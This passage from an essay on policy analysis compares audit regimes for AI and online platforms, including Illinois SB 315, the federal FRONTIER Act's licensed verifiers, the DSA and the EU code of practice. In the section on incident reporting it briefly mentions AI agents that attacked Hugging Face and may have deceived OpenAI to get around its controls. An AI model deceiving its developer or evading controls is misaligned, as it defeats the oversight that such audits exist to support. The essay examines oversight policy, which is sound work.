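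The city did little to check whether employers complied. In December 2025 the state comptroller reviewed the city consumer protection department's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible breach among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. These breaches were not proven, but such a large gap suggests that employers had little to fear from ignoring the law.

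### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. Online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an annual audit of whether they meet their duties under the Act. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance and give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each duty. Companies may redact the published report, but the Commission gets the full version.

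The Commission also investigates platforms itself, so in principle anyone can compare its findings with the auditor's opinion on the same duty. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's auditor had to examine the same three duties. Whatever the auditor concluded, this case is a poor test of its work, because it already knew where to look. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. A much better test would be a case where an auditor found a platform compliant with a duty before the Commission showed any interest in it.

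Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new Illinois audits to those under the Digital Services Act. They are only partly alike, because European auditors check platforms mainly against duties written by legislators, while Illinois auditors will check developers largely against the developers' own promises.

### What Illinois will audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires some AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the state laws. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

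The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a policy for managing *catastrophic risks*. These are risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the internal use of models. The auditor then assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

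The audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer decides how strict to be. If a framework promises biological-weapons tests on every model and the auditor finds an untested model, the auditor should report a deviation. If the framework had promised tests "where appropriate", the same auditor might find nothing to report. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. It can also weaken the framework during the year if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

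The section that auditors must audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor arguably has to consider whether the developer's public safety claims are true. For example, an auditor might have asked whether Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" was misleading when METR's figure was 1.97. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a cautious auditor may read the ban narrowly.

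The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section of the law. Read literally, the law requires the auditor to check only whether the developer's framework covers incidents and whether the developer followed that framework, not whether it reported its incidents. The definition of an incident is also narrow, since a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The agents' attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as an incident only if officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

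To qualify, an auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have "a financial interest" in the other. The law doesn't define that phrase. The rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned Anthropic shares, but it is less clear whether it would exclude Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's products to its clients.

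The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The law doesn't mention interviews. It protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor. An engineer at OpenAI who remembers the three dismissals might therefore reasonably prefer to report a danger to the attorney general rather than the auditor.

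Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy. This is a serious weakness because the redactions in METR's November review removed most of the best evidence, and under this law no official would have a clear right to read such evidence.

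The Act penalizes developers but sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a worthless report. A developer that never hires an auditor can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first fine is no more than Brundage and colleagues' minimum price for an AAL-2 audit, and at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

### The two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

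The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require more. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording but would give the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so it would be harder for developers to pass the audit by promising little.

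For the largest developers, the bill adds a review of whether their safety measures are good enough. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed by the department, would carry it out. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two reviews to marking an essay. A teacher can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer.

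| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | Whether the developer's measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
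| Who may do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest | A licensed IVO that the developer chooses |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | The same, but officials can review the redactions |
| What the reviewer risks | No specific penalty | Loss of its licence |

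The IVO would judge safety, but by an unusual measure. The bill defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A hypothetical model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion. Many people would want a lower risk than that whatever the benefits. A developer could also easily exaggerate the benefits, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either side of the comparison.

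The reporting rules are much better. Sending the report to the government and the developer together makes it hard to suppress. The IVO must describe any material limit on its scope or access, so a dispute like Apollo's with OpenAI would have to appear in the report. If new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. This rule nearly achieves what Brundage and colleagues wanted, which was for audit conclusions to lapse when conditions change.

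King, who supports the bill, points out that under its thresholds a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and avoid the IVO assessment because it has nothing to sell yet. He also wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold, which the bill only lets them raise. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the rules altogether.

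The bill could also create a period with weaker audits or none. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would prevent states from imposing new audit obligations on AI developers, and this clause is aimed at laws like the one in Illinois. The federal compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law. The IVO assessments would start a year after the department licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client, and that date is unknown.

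Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate who doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

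### Would competing verifiers be strict?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed something like IVOs in 2023. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a version in which developers volunteer and, if an IVO certifies them, get partial protection from lawsuits. The protection is meant to give developers a reason to accept scrutiny. It also makes false assurance more harmful, because an undeserved certificate could reduce the compensation victims recover as well as mislead readers.

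The FRONTIER Act makes the assessment compulsory and gives the protection to the IVO instead. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries resulting from its wilful misconduct. A reasonable argument for this immunity is that a nonprofit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work without it. But the immunity protects a careless IVO as fully as a careful one. It would largely remove the fear of being sued, which is one of the main reasons for a financial auditor to be thorough.

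Scholl thinks competition would make IVOs lenient, as it did the credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. Customers may not correct the problem. A building's buyer wants strict fire rules because they could be inside when it burns, but a company that buys an AI model bears only a small part of the risk that the model helps a terrorist. Some customers may even see light oversight as a sign that the developer focuses on useful features.

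King replies, in effect, that an IVO would have a reason to do excellent work because it would build a track record. But he adds that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Scholl is worried about two of those preferences, speed and a low price. A developer would value competence much less if it only wanted to pass than if it wanted to learn about its own problems.

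The threat of losing a licence is a better safeguard. Fathom (2026) argues that IVOs would be accountable because the government could revoke an IVO's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". The earlier model of a self-interested auditor shows how much this might help. In that example, a critical report cost the auditor $3 million in expected future business and exposure of an omission cost it $20 million, so the chance of exposure had to be at least 15% to keep the auditor honest. If the auditor has six clients worth $10 million each and loses all of them with its licence, exposure costs it $60 million, and the chance of exposure only has to be 5%.

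The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be frank. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A prudent IVO would therefore write down its doubts. But it might list every doubt it could think of, as companies do with the risk factors in a share prospectus, and bury the important ones.

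All this depends on somebody finding the omissions. If the government waits for an assessment to fail "in the field", it may not learn that an IVO was lenient until after a catastrophe, and before then the IVO would benefit from being lenient. But the bill also lets the Department of Commerce demand a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. If officials ordered these checks often and chose the cases at random, Scholl's objection would be much weaker. The bill doesn't require them to do this, though, and officials who want faster AI development may not order the checks.

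Scholl also rejects random assignment, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the IVOs' methods. I'm not convinced it would. The auditors in Gujarat didn't choose their plants, but in the second year the most accurate ones earned more. IVOs could compete in the same way for licences and bonuses, without competing to please developers. Miles Brundage has suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research. An opinion article in Accounting Today likewise argues that auditors need much stronger independence than the bill requires.

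### Rules that stop short of an audit

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Both states make large developers publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. A developer could meet the assessor requirement by describing a week of outside model testing, and no outsider would have to check whether it followed the rest of its framework. The states can punish false statements and unreported incidents, but officials would have to discover them without a mandatory audit.

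The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time to test their most capable models. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators examine models, not the whole company. Each company defines acceptable risk in its own framework, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. The office receives the detailed results, but the public may see only a summary. The code sets no penalty for a bad evaluator, though the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act.

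Evaluators have also written rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that published AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. Because of AEF-1, readers know how little time SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra, which helps them judge how likely SecureBio was to detect a problem. But the standard could not ensure that SecureBio had more time. An evaluator that refused to work in such conditions would make the standard much stronger, but the developer might then turn to a less strict evaluator.

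A developer that wants more than a test of its model could commission a compliance review. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the research organisation GovAI, describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways to answer six questions about such a review:

1. Who conducts it?
2. What information can the reviewer use?
3. How does the reviewer assess compliance?
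4. What do outsiders learn?
5. How do the findings affect development and deployment?
6. When does it take place?

Illinois law at least partly answers every question but the fifth. Auditors must recommend ways to improve compliance, but a developer can publish a report that finds serious problems and still release its next model immediately, though it might later be fined for breaking its framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have 14 days to tell the IVO how they will respond to its recommendations, and the IVO would then have a week to give the developer its opinion on whether the response was enough. The developer would have to pass that opinion on to the government within 30 days of receiving the assessment. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.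 The government would have few ways to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent, and Fathom itself wants it to have more.

GovAI's paper also lists the drawbacks of compliance reviews, which include security risks, expense and damage to the company's reputation. Reputational damage hurts the developer but often benefits everyone else, since readers would learn very little from a review that could never embarrass anyone.

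### Who would inspect the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects AI auditors, as the PCAOB does for the auditors of listed American companies. Illinois has created nothing like it. The state will receive redacted reports, but it has no power to license auditors, routinely inspect their working papers or bar those who do poor work. If a developer hires a lenient auditor in 2028, the state may not be able to tell.

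The Department of Commerce would come closer to being such an inspector under the FRONTIER Act, because it could read unredacted assessments and supporting evidence, order repeat assessments and revoke licences. But it would oversee only the IVOs, and the bill creates no licence for the people who conduct the ordinary compliance audits. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are of the AI industry. Its reports might reveal that all the largest developers had chosen the same cheap IVO.

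Licensing also requires officials to know what a good audit is. On the panel that Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that legislators must first define what an audit would measure and against what standard. Industry groups have an interest in slow progress, but he has a point, because an inspector without a standard has little basis for judging an auditor's work.

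The table gives my judgment of how well each rule deals with the four weaknesses that can make an audit empty.

| Rule | Scope | Verification | Notice | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Poor, since employers decide whether it covers them | Fair, since the auditor calculates the results but others supply the data | Poor | Fair, but the employer chooses the auditor |
| Digital Services Act | Good, since the auditor must cover each duty | Good on paper, since the auditor must reach reasonable assurance | Poor | Fair, with limits on other work for the client |
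| Illinois SB 315 | Fair, since it includes internal models but relies on the developer's own framework | Fair, with wide access to documents | Poor | Weak, since the developer chooses and pays |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Fair, with minimum requirements for the framework | Good, with access to staff and systems | Poor | Weak, for the same reason as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Good, since it covers the adequacy of safety measures | Good, if officials order repeat assessments | Fair, since assessment is continuous | Fair, since the IVO needs a licence but the developer chooses it |
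| EU code of practice | Fair for models, poor for the company as a whole | Depends on what counts as adequate access | Poor | Fair, but the developer chooses the evaluator |
| AEF-1 | Depends on the contract | Helps readers judge the access | Poor | Helps readers see conflicts of interest |

California and New York are not in the table because they have no audit to judge.

None of these rules gives an auditor an explicit right to arrive unannounced, though this would be one of the easier gaps to close. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs "timely access upon request" to records, staff and systems, and requires the department to write regulations within 180 days that set the minimum requirements for assessments. Those regulations could define "timely" as the same day for existing logs and test records, which a developer has no good reason to spend a week preparing. In Illinois, an auditor could ask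 for the same access in its contract, but a developer that disliked the request could hire another auditor.
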